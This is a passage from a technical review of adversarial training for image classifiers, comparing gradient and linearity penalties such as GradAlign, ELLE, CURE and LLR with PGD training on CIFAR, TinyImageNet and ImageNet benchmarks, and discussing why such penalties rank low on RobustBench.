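Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measure of alignment into a penalty on FGSM training:

L(x + δ_FGSM) + λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) )

Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the clean image and use its sign to make the FGSM example.
2. Draw a random η and compute the gradient at x + η.
3. Add the penalty to the loss on the FGSM example and update the weights, differentiating through both gradients.

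The penalty applies only to changes in the gradient's direction, not its size. It doesn't penalize a steep but linear loss, because FGSM already finds the worst-case perturbation there.

Double backpropagation accounts for most of GradAlign's compute. GradAlign takes 12 passes per batch, counting five for each of its two gradients, as for CURE, and two for training on the attacked image. That is three times as many as FGSM training and the same as PGD-5. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, timed 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 15.89 minutes with GradAlign and 5.06 with FGSM, a ratio of 3.1.

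RobustBench lists GradAlign at 43.93% under AutoAttack, 0.7 points above the PreActResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues trained with the Fast method. Adding a second attack step is an alternative to GradAlign. Golgooni and colleagues compared the two using the same architecture, 30 epochs and two seeds. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

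| Training | Passes per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 12 | 47.58 | 24.52 |
| PGD-2 | 6 | 48.43 | 26.72 |
| PGD-10 | 22 | 50.04 | 26.79 |

PGD-2 did better than GradAlign on both datasets and used half as many passes. Its 0.9-point lead on CIFAR-10 is small given only two seeds, but its 2.2-point lead on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the variation between runs.

GradAlign helped most at larger perturbations. In the original tests, which went up to ε = 16/255, it was the only fast method that never collapsed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found it hard to tune above 16/255. At 26/255, only one of the seven values of λ they tried, λ = 1, avoided both catastrophic overfitting and a network that gives the same answer for every image. This constant network is perfectly linear, yet its GradAlign penalty rose to 1, because the direction of a near-zero gradient is mostly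 noise. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, GradAlign's AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 averaged 27.92% with a standard deviation of 19.63 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

### ELLE

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid double backpropagation by testing linearity with loss values alone. Their penalty, ELLE, is the interpolation error that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured on the Swin networks. With two random points a and b in the allowed region and a random number t between 0 and 1, it is:

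( L((1 − t)a + tb) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b) )²

In the one-pixel example with a at u = 0, b at u = 1 and t = ½, the loss has risen by 1 at the midpoint but not at either end, so the penalty is 1. For a smooth loss, the bracketed quantity is approximately −½t(1 − t) times the second derivative along the line from a to b. ELLE therefore penalizes curvature, like CURE, but in random directions and without computing a gradient with respect to the pixels.

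A variant, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when needed. The penalty's weight starts at zero, jumps to its maximum whenever the error exceeds its past average by two standard deviations, and then decays.

ELLE's three extra points require six more passes, so it takes 10 passes per batch, compared with four for FGSM. On CIFAR-10, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured a training time of 6.29 minutes, only 24% longer than FGSM's, probably because small images leave a large GPU with spare capacity. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured increases of 47% on CIFAR-10 and 138% on TinyImageNet, the latter close to the 150% expected from the pass count. ELLE also raised peak memory on TinyImageNet from 4.56 to 8.85 GB, while GradAlign needed 6.76 GB.

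Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their penalties with three others in single-step training of a PreActResNet-18. The table gives averages in percent, with the same ε in training and testing.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, simplified | 75.02 | 42.18 | 42.81 | 16.92 |
| CURE | 77.74 | 43.60 | 52.49 | 18.25 |
| GradAlign | 80.50 | 44.66 | 44.35 | 17.46 |
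| ELLE | 80.13 | 42.78 | 59.73 | 18.28 |
| ELLE-A | 79.81 | 44.32 | 59.21 | 18.03 |
| PGD-10 | 79.11 | 46.95 | 59.64 | 24.77 |

At 8/255, GradAlign and ELLE-A are nearly tied, and both are more than two points behind PGD-10. At 16/255, the penalties differ little in robust accuracy, but ELLE and ELLE-A have much higher clean accuracy. The LLR row understates the original method because Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced LLR's search for the worst linearity error with a random perturbation.

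CURE's 43.60% is almost ten points above the 33.70% of the original ResNet-18, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained without attacked images. The architectures and schedules differ slightly, but another experiment also suggests that the attacked images are the main source of robustness. On SVHN at ε = 12/255, a network trained with ELLE and FGSM examples had 32.17% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 5.07% for one trained with ELLE and clean images only.

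### Changing the attack instead

Several methods, including N-FGSM and l^p-FGSM, prevent the collapse without a penalty by changing the single attack step. Golgooni and colleagues, for example, leave the smallest gradients out of that step.

Golgooni and colleagues argue that the sign function is the weak point of FGSM. If a pixel's gradient is almost zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip its sign and move that pixel's perturbation from +ε to −ε. Many such flips make the training examples change abruptly from one epoch to the next, and they observed very large weight updates in the epoch of the collapse. On CIFAR-10, their method ZeroGrad sets the smallest 35% of an image's gradient entries to zero before taking the step. Their second method, MultiGrad, computes the gradient at three random starting points and perturbs only the pixels where all three gradients have the same sign. ZeroGrad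 and MultiGrad reached 47.55% and 47.85% accuracy under PGD-50, almost the same as GradAlign's 47.58%.

Pan and Yao's benchmark gives a broader comparison under AutoAttack. They trained every method for 100 epochs with the same settings and three seeds, using a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 for TinyImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and time relative to FGSM. GAT and NuAT penalize differences between outputs.

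| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94 | 25.00 | 18.15 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 2.81 | 4.43 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 21.21 | 18.81 | 1.47 | 2.38 |
| GAT | 49.15 | 22.06 | 11.33 | 1.44 | 1.77 |
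| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 1.47 | 1.89 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 3.48 | 3.52 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

GradAlign's robust accuracy is 0.2 points higher than N-FGSM's on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. These differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, and GradAlign takes almost three times as long to train. On TinyImageNet, it is slower than PGD training and less robust than N-FGSM. The single-step methods all use weight averaging, so the comparable PGD baseline is the one in the last row, which also uses it.

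FGSM scores well above zero here because Pan and Yao tested the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10, which usually comes from before a collapse. Choosing the checkpoint this way did not protect ELLE, whose CIFAR-10 score has a standard deviation of 25.27 points, consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. ELLE's average under PGD-50 was still 47.19%, so the failed run must have looked reasonably robust to PGD. ELLE had never collapsed in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests with their chosen penalty weights, which suggests that the weight needs to be tuned for each training recipe.

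The case for a penalty is stronger at large perturbations, where noise alone can fail. Abad Rocamora and colleagues added ELLE-A to N-FGSM and measured AutoAttack accuracy in percent:

| Dataset and architecture | ε | N-FGSM | With ELLE-A | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | 46.45 | 46.70 | 53.00 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 12/255 | 21.18 | 26.35 | 32.98 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 16/255 | 20.59 | 20.48 | 24.77 |
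| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 16/255 | 20.54 | 21.28 | 26.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 26/255 | 3.31 | 12.22 | 14.61 |

Adding a penalty to N-FGSM gives large gains where N-FGSM breaks down and almost none elsewhere. No penalty alone matched N-FGSM's 20.59% at ε = 16/255 in the fourth column of the previous comparison. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, where N-FGSM was stable, adding ELLE-A lowered its accuracy under PGD-50 from 44.54% to 42.20%.

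Adaptive attack steps may also work for large perturbations. At ε = 12/255 on CIFAR-10, Mehouachi and Jabari report 41.09% accuracy under PGD-50 for l^p-FGSM, compared with 36.82% for N-FGSM and 35.16% for GradAlign. Under AutoAttack, l^p-FGSM's lead over N-FGSM falls from 4.3 points to 2.0, but l^p-FGSM needs neither noise nor a penalty to stay stable.

### Penalizing changes in the outputs

GAT (guided adversarial training) and NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training) use a penalty mainly to raise the accuracy of single-step training. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues write it, GAT's penalty is the squared difference between the outputs at two points,

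‖f(x) − f(x + η)‖₂²

where η moves each pixel by either +ε or −ε at random. NuAT collects these differences for a whole batch in a matrix and penalizes its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Both resemble TRADES in comparing outputs a full ε apart, but a random perturbation takes the place of a search for the worst one.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, NuAT comes within 0.4 points of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 in 42% of the time. But it is the least robust method compared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and GAT also does badly on TinyImageNet. Neither penalty stops catastrophic overfitting at larger ε. GAT scored 0.54% under AutoAttack at 16/255 on a PreActResNet-18, and adding ELLE-A raised this to 13.83%, well below N-FGSM's score.

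Mehouachi and Jabari ran a more controlled test with Pan and Yao's code. To l^p-FGSM they added a noisy starting point x₀ and a consistency penalty of 10/C times the squared difference between the logits at x₀ and at the attacked image, where C is the number of classes. They made the same two additions to FGSM. The results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Time relative to FGSM |
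|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1.00 |
| FGSM, noise and penalty | 71.14 | 45.96 | 1.40 |
| l^p-FGSM | 82.18 | 46.77 | 1.02 |
| l^p-FGSM, noise and penalty | 78.23 | 49.62 | 1.42 |

Adding noise and the penalty raised l^p-FGSM's robust accuracy by 2.9 points, many times the variation between seeds, but lowered its clean accuracy by 4.0 points. Part of the gain may therefore come from the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The penalty's share is unknown because the noise was added with it. One of the three FGSM runs collapsed despite both additions, so l^p-FGSM's stability came from its adaptive step.

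### Adding a penalty to multi-step training

These tests of GradAlign, ELLE, GAT and NuAT all used a single attack step, so they don't show whether a gradient, Jacobian or curvature penalty would improve PGD-10 or TRADES.

Linearity penalties may add little to multi-step adversarial training, which already makes the loss nearly linear. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tracked GradAlign's and ELLE's measures during PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10, and both stayed low throughout. Qin and colleagues likewise measured small linearity errors after training with four or more PGD steps. Penalties on gradient size or output differences could still help, because they target different properties.

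Compute is less of an obstacle here than in single-step training. Penalizing the gradient at the attacked image increases the final two passes of a training step to five, so a PGD-10 step takes 25 passes instead of 22, an increase of 14%. The same three passes would allow one and a half more attack steps, but extra steps add very little. Qin and colleagues gained almost nothing beyond four steps, and Golgooni and colleagues gained only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1 on CIFAR-100 by going from two steps to ten. A penalty that reliably added even half a point would therefore be a better use of compute than a longer attack. Longer training is not a strong alternative either, because adversarially trained networks tend to overfit.

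Weight averaging is a much stronger baseline. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised PGD training's AutoAttack accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on TinyImageNet, with about 1% more training time on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points. If a penalty gains two or three points over PGD training without averaging, it may only be reducing the same overfitting that averaging reduces, while using more compute. The gain would count in the penalty's favour only if it remained when the weights were also averaged.

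LLR came closest to a positive result when, with its full search, it beat adversarial training by three points on CIFAR-10, more than extra PGD steps have added. But LLR replaces the loss on attacked images with a penalty, so the comparison doesn't measure what the penalty would add to adversarial training. Qin and colleagues also report no repeated runs and mention no weight averaging for the baseline. Averaging helped enough in the later benchmark that it could have erased a three-point lead.

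## Why do these penalties rarely appear near the top of robustness leaderboards?

LLR is the highest-ranked penalty on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, at 69th of 99, with robust accuracy 21 points below the leader's. Most of that gap comes from synthetic training data and larger networks, which researchers have combined with adversarial training but apparently never with a penalty. On ImageNet, with a leading architecture and training recipe, the input-gradient penalty still trails adversarial training, but only by about five points. Attacks below use ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

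### The ranks in 2020 and 2026

RobustBench ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack score unless another attack lowered accuracy further. The table lists the leader and the entries from methods discussed so far that use a sensitivity penalty, as of April 2026. Accuracies are in percent.

| Rank | Method | Published | Architecture | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
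| 1 | Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 69 | LLR | 2019 | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28 | 52.84 |
| 80 | GradAlign | 2020 | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84 | 43.93 |
| 87 | CURE | 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11 | 38.50 |
| 95 | Manifold regularization, apparently an early version | 2020 | ResNet-18 | 90.84 | 1.35 |
| 97 | JARN | 2020 | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79 | 0.26 |

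GradAlign adds its penalty to single-step adversarial training, so it is a hybrid. The CURE row lists the architecture reported by Croce and Hein, because the leaderboard's label appears to be wrong.

LLR ranked fifth of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 when Croce and Hein first ran AutoAttack in 2020. Three of the four networks ahead of it used extra training data, and the other was the larger, early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. LLR's score has not changed since, but 68 networks now rank above it, 63 of which were not in the 2020 comparison.

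The list is also out of date. In May 2026, the software documentation by Croce and colleagues still showed the same top ten, and no CIFAR-10 entry has a publication date after 2024. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in August 2025 that RobustBench's code had last changed on 31 March 2025. The ranks are therefore weak evidence about methods from 2025 and 2026.

### How the top ten were made

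All of the top ten entries rely on adversarial training with at least 20 million synthetic images. Six are networks trained that way, and they come from only four papers. The other four add something to an adversarially trained network.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) established the basic recipe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used it to produce up to 50 million new ones. They then trained classifiers with TRADES at β = 5, using the smooth activation function SiLU and averaging the weights over time. A fifth of each batch came from the original images and the rest from the generated ones. Each epoch used 50,000 images regardless of how many had been generated, so a larger synthetic set reduced repetition without increasing the compute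 per epoch. The resulting networks rank fifth (70.69%) and tenth (67.31%).

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, scaled up this recipe, using ten attack steps per image. They generated 300 million images and mixed in one original image for every seven synthetic ones. They trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images, counting repeats, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their scaling laws also led them to the smaller network in third place.

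Two of the four add-on entries insert the MeanSparse component into a trained network. The other two combine an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 with a ResNet-152 and have clean accuracy above 95%, the highest in the top ten. All four are less robust than a directly trained network of the same architecture on the list. They rank high because the networks they build on were adversarially trained.

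Newer work also builds on adversarial training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) changes how a finished, adversarially trained network makes its final decision and fine-tunes only that part. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* keeps adversarial training and also trains the classifier's internal features to match those of a diffusion model. An add-on can start from the best available network, but replacing the attacks with a penalty requires repeating the entire training run.

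### How much comes from data, size and the loss

Comparing entries with the same architecture gives a rough idea of how much each ingredient contributes. The table combines AutoAttack scores from RobustBench with those that Wang and colleagues report. Training for every network in the table included attacked images. Accuracies are in percent and gains are in percentage points.

| What changes | What stays the same | Before | After | Gain |
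|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million synthetic images instead of none | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20 | 70.69 | 13.5 |
| 50 million synthetic images instead of 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.54 | 70.69 | 5.2 |
| A better image generator | WideResNet-28-10, 1 million images | 60.75 | 63.96 | 3.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16 instead of 28-10 | 1 million images | 63.35 | 65.54 | 2.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16 instead of 28-10 | 100 million images from an older generator | 63.44 | 66.11 | 2.7 |
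| A different divergence in the loss | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million images | 67.31 | 67.73 | 0.4 |

Data has by far the largest effect. The first row overstates it somewhat, because the network with synthetic images trained for 2,000 epochs and the other for 200. But the effects of extra data and longer training are hard to separate, because adversarially trained networks usually overfit if they train for long on 50,000 images, and Wang and colleagues found that their synthetic images eliminated this overfitting.

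Larger networks help mainly when there is enough training data. A WideResNet-70-16 needs about seven times as much arithmetic per pass as a WideResNet-28-10 and scores two to three points higher in the table. Without extra data, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.3 points from replacing a WideResNet-34-20 with a WideResNet-70-16, which needs about 40% more arithmetic.

Changing the loss has little effect once architecture and data match, at least among losses that use attacked images. Besides the last row of the table, three WideResNet-28-10 entries from different papers each used 1 million synthetic images, and all scored between 60.75% and 61.04%.

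On these figures, the 20.9-point gap between LLR and the leader has roughly three parts. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, trained without extra data, scores 4.4 points above LLR. Synthetic data and longer training add 13.5 points with that architecture, and the leader's even larger network and dataset add the remaining 3.0. Almost four-fifths of the gap therefore comes from more data, longer training or larger networks. The loss function can explain only part of the other 4.4 points, because Gowal and colleagues' network is also about seven times as large as LLR's. This breakdown assumes that LLR would benefit from data and size as much as adversarial training does, which nobody has tested.

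The rest of the training recipe also matters. Among WideResNet-34-10 entries without extra data, Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy, and one published in 2022 has 58.04%. Better recipes and synthetic data don't fully explain CURE's low rank, because CURE is also 5.5 points behind Mądry and colleagues' network, which itself ranks only 79th. JARN ranks low because AutoAttack succeeds against it on almost every image.

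### The penalized networks on the ImageNet list

The ImageNet list is a better test of the penalty itself, because its penalized networks use the same architectures and nearly the same recipe as some of the top-ranked networks. In May 2026, the documentation by Croce and colleagues listed 30 ImageNet networks, slightly fewer than the full leaderboard. The Swin-L that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with the input-gradient penalty ranked 13th, and their Swin-B ranked 15th. The table compares both, in percent, with the versions that Liu and colleagues trained adversarially.

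| Architecture | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust | Gap in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 77.76 | 51.56 | 76.16 | 56.16 | 4.6 |
| Swin-L | 79.36 | 53.82 | 78.92 | 59.56 | 5.7 |

The penalized Swin-L has the second-highest clean accuracy on the list, behind an ensemble. The penalized networks are also more robust than many adversarially trained ones. For example, an adversarially trained Swin-B from a 2022 paper has 38.30% robust accuracy, 13 points less than the penalized Swin-B. On this architecture, the choice of training recipe made more difference than the choice between a penalty and adversarial training.

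A penalty can also supplement adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned their adversarially trained Swin-B for one epoch with the gradient penalty computed at attacked images. Robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, enough for eighth place on this list, while clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%. Changes this small could reflect the usual trade-off between robust and clean accuracy.

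### Is the accuracy gap large enough to explain the ranks?

There is direct evidence that models trained with most penalties are less robust than adversarially trained models at these perturbation sizes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks with both methods, and the penalty's robust accuracy was 4.5 points lower on Swin-B and 2.5 points lower on a small CIFAR-10 network, although their CIFAR-10 baseline was weak. LLR is an exception, with about the same robust accuracy as well-trained adversarial baselines of its time.

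A gap of this size would probably keep a penalty out of first place, but it doesn't explain why the penalties rank near the bottom. If the leading network were trained with a penalty and lost 4.5 points, it would score 69.2% and rank seventh. If it kept 92% of its robust accuracy, as the penalized Swin-B did relative to its baseline, it would score about 67.7%, roughly level with ninth place. Adding five points to LLR's score would move it up only to 40th.

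### Has anyone tried a penalty with this much data?

No one seems to have trained a gradient, Jacobian or curvature penalty on tens of millions of synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Data and scale are well known to help adversarial training, but the claim that they would help a penalty as much is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it.

Synthetic images help adversarial training largely by reducing overfitting, and networks trained with penalties may overfit less to begin with. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, the adversarially trained network overfitted severely, but the one trained with the gradient penalty was not very robust even on its training images, a problem that more data would not solve.

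The penalized Swin-B has a different weakness. Its loss is flat at clean images but not a short distance away from them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this on validation images, which the network had not seen in training, so the flatness already carries over to new clean images. Training on more clean images may therefore do little to flatten the loss in the surrounding region, where the attack succeeds.

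The Swin networks are the only evidence here on how the penalty scales with network size. Moving from Swin-B to Swin-L added 3.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training and 2.3 with the penalty. The 1.1-point difference between these gains is about as large as the sampling error for 5,000 test images, so it is weak evidence that the penalty benefits less from a larger network.

The missing experiment would not require the leader's compute. Bartoldson and colleagues approximate the number of training operations in their adversarial runs by

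operations ≈ 7,822 × parameters × training images processed

The WideResNet-28-10 in tenth place has about 37 million parameters and processed 120 million images over 2,400 epochs, which gives 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a fortieth of the leader's total. That would take about one day on a single H100 GPU at their estimate of its peak speed. A real run would take several times longer because GPUs rarely reach peak speed, and generating the images takes extra compute. But a gradient penalty would need fewer than a quarter of the passes of ten-step adversarial training. Training this network with the penalty on the same 20 million images would show directly how much of the penalties' low ranking comes from data.

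### ReLU and double backpropagation

The gradient penalty failed almost completely on a ResNet-50 with ReLU but recovered with smooth activations, which is direct evidence that the activation function can make a penalty fail. ReLU probably held back some of the early work, but its effect on the leaderboard is less clear. LLR, the highest-ranked penalty, already used the smooth function softplus, so ReLU cannot explain its rank. CURE compares gradients a finite distance apart, which partly avoids the problem with ReLU.

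ReLU is also not an obstacle to trying a penalty on the models now at the top of the leaderboard, because the networks of Wang and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues all use SiLU, one of the two activation functions with which the penalty worked on ResNet-50. Other difficulties could remain, such as the sensitivity to the optimizer and warm-up that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found on ImageNet.

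### Would counting training cost change the ranking?

RobustBench has no column for training compute, so using less compute doesn't improve a method's rank. For example, four methods designed to make adversarial training faster, including the hybrid GradAlign, rank between 78th and 83rd, close to CURE.

If leaderboards ranked methods by robust accuracy per unit of compute, the gradient penalty would place above multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, but CURE and LLR would not move up on CIFAR-10.

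The saved compute could also be used to train a larger network on more images. The first-place entry used about 41 times as much compute as the tenth and scored 6.4 points higher, or 1.2 points per doubling. Replacing ten-step adversarial training with the gradient penalty cuts the number of passes by a factor of 4.4, slightly more than two doublings. At the same rate, using the saved compute for scale would recover about 2.5 points, roughly half of the gap measured on Swin-B. This estimate is optimistic if penalties gain less from scale than adversarial training does, and some of the 6.4 points came from better synthetic images rather than compute.

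### Missing submissions

Few penalties are on the list, and the most recent of them date from 2020. Croce and colleagues explain that RobustBench grew out of the AutoAttack leaderboard. LLR, CURE and JARN were all in the AutoAttack paper, so they may be listed more because Croce and Hein chose those networks than because researchers wanted to submit penalties. To submit a new network, researchers mainly need to run the standard evaluation and open a request on the project's code page. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet networks are on the list, but their CIFAR-10 network is not.

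Missing submissions explain why few penalties are listed, but not why those penalties rank low, because the unsubmitted networks would rank low too. The table shows where four of these networks would have ranked on the April 2026 list.

| Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty | 41.31 | 85 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty | 39.60 | 87 |
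| Jin and Rinard's later manifold regularization | 36.90 | 88 |
| SOAR | at most 18.25 | 94 or lower |

Finlay and Oberman measured their score with four other attacks on 1,000 images, so AutoAttack might lower it further.

### Distrust of methods that shrink gradients

Researchers may avoid these penalties because earlier defenses with small or misleading gradients turned out not to be robust, though the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues write that people commonly believe gradient penalties are much inferior, but they do not trace that belief to those earlier failures. The failed attempts to reproduce CURE and LLR could also have discouraged people.

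The AutoAttack results give little reason to distrust penalties in particular, even if such distrust did help keep them off the top of leaderboards. Seven of the 25 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 scored more than 20 points below their reported robust accuracy. Five of the seven were trained with variants of adversarial training, and none with LLR, CURE or JARN. Researchers kept working on adversarial training despite its broken variants, perhaps because the original version had held up and later versions kept improving on it.
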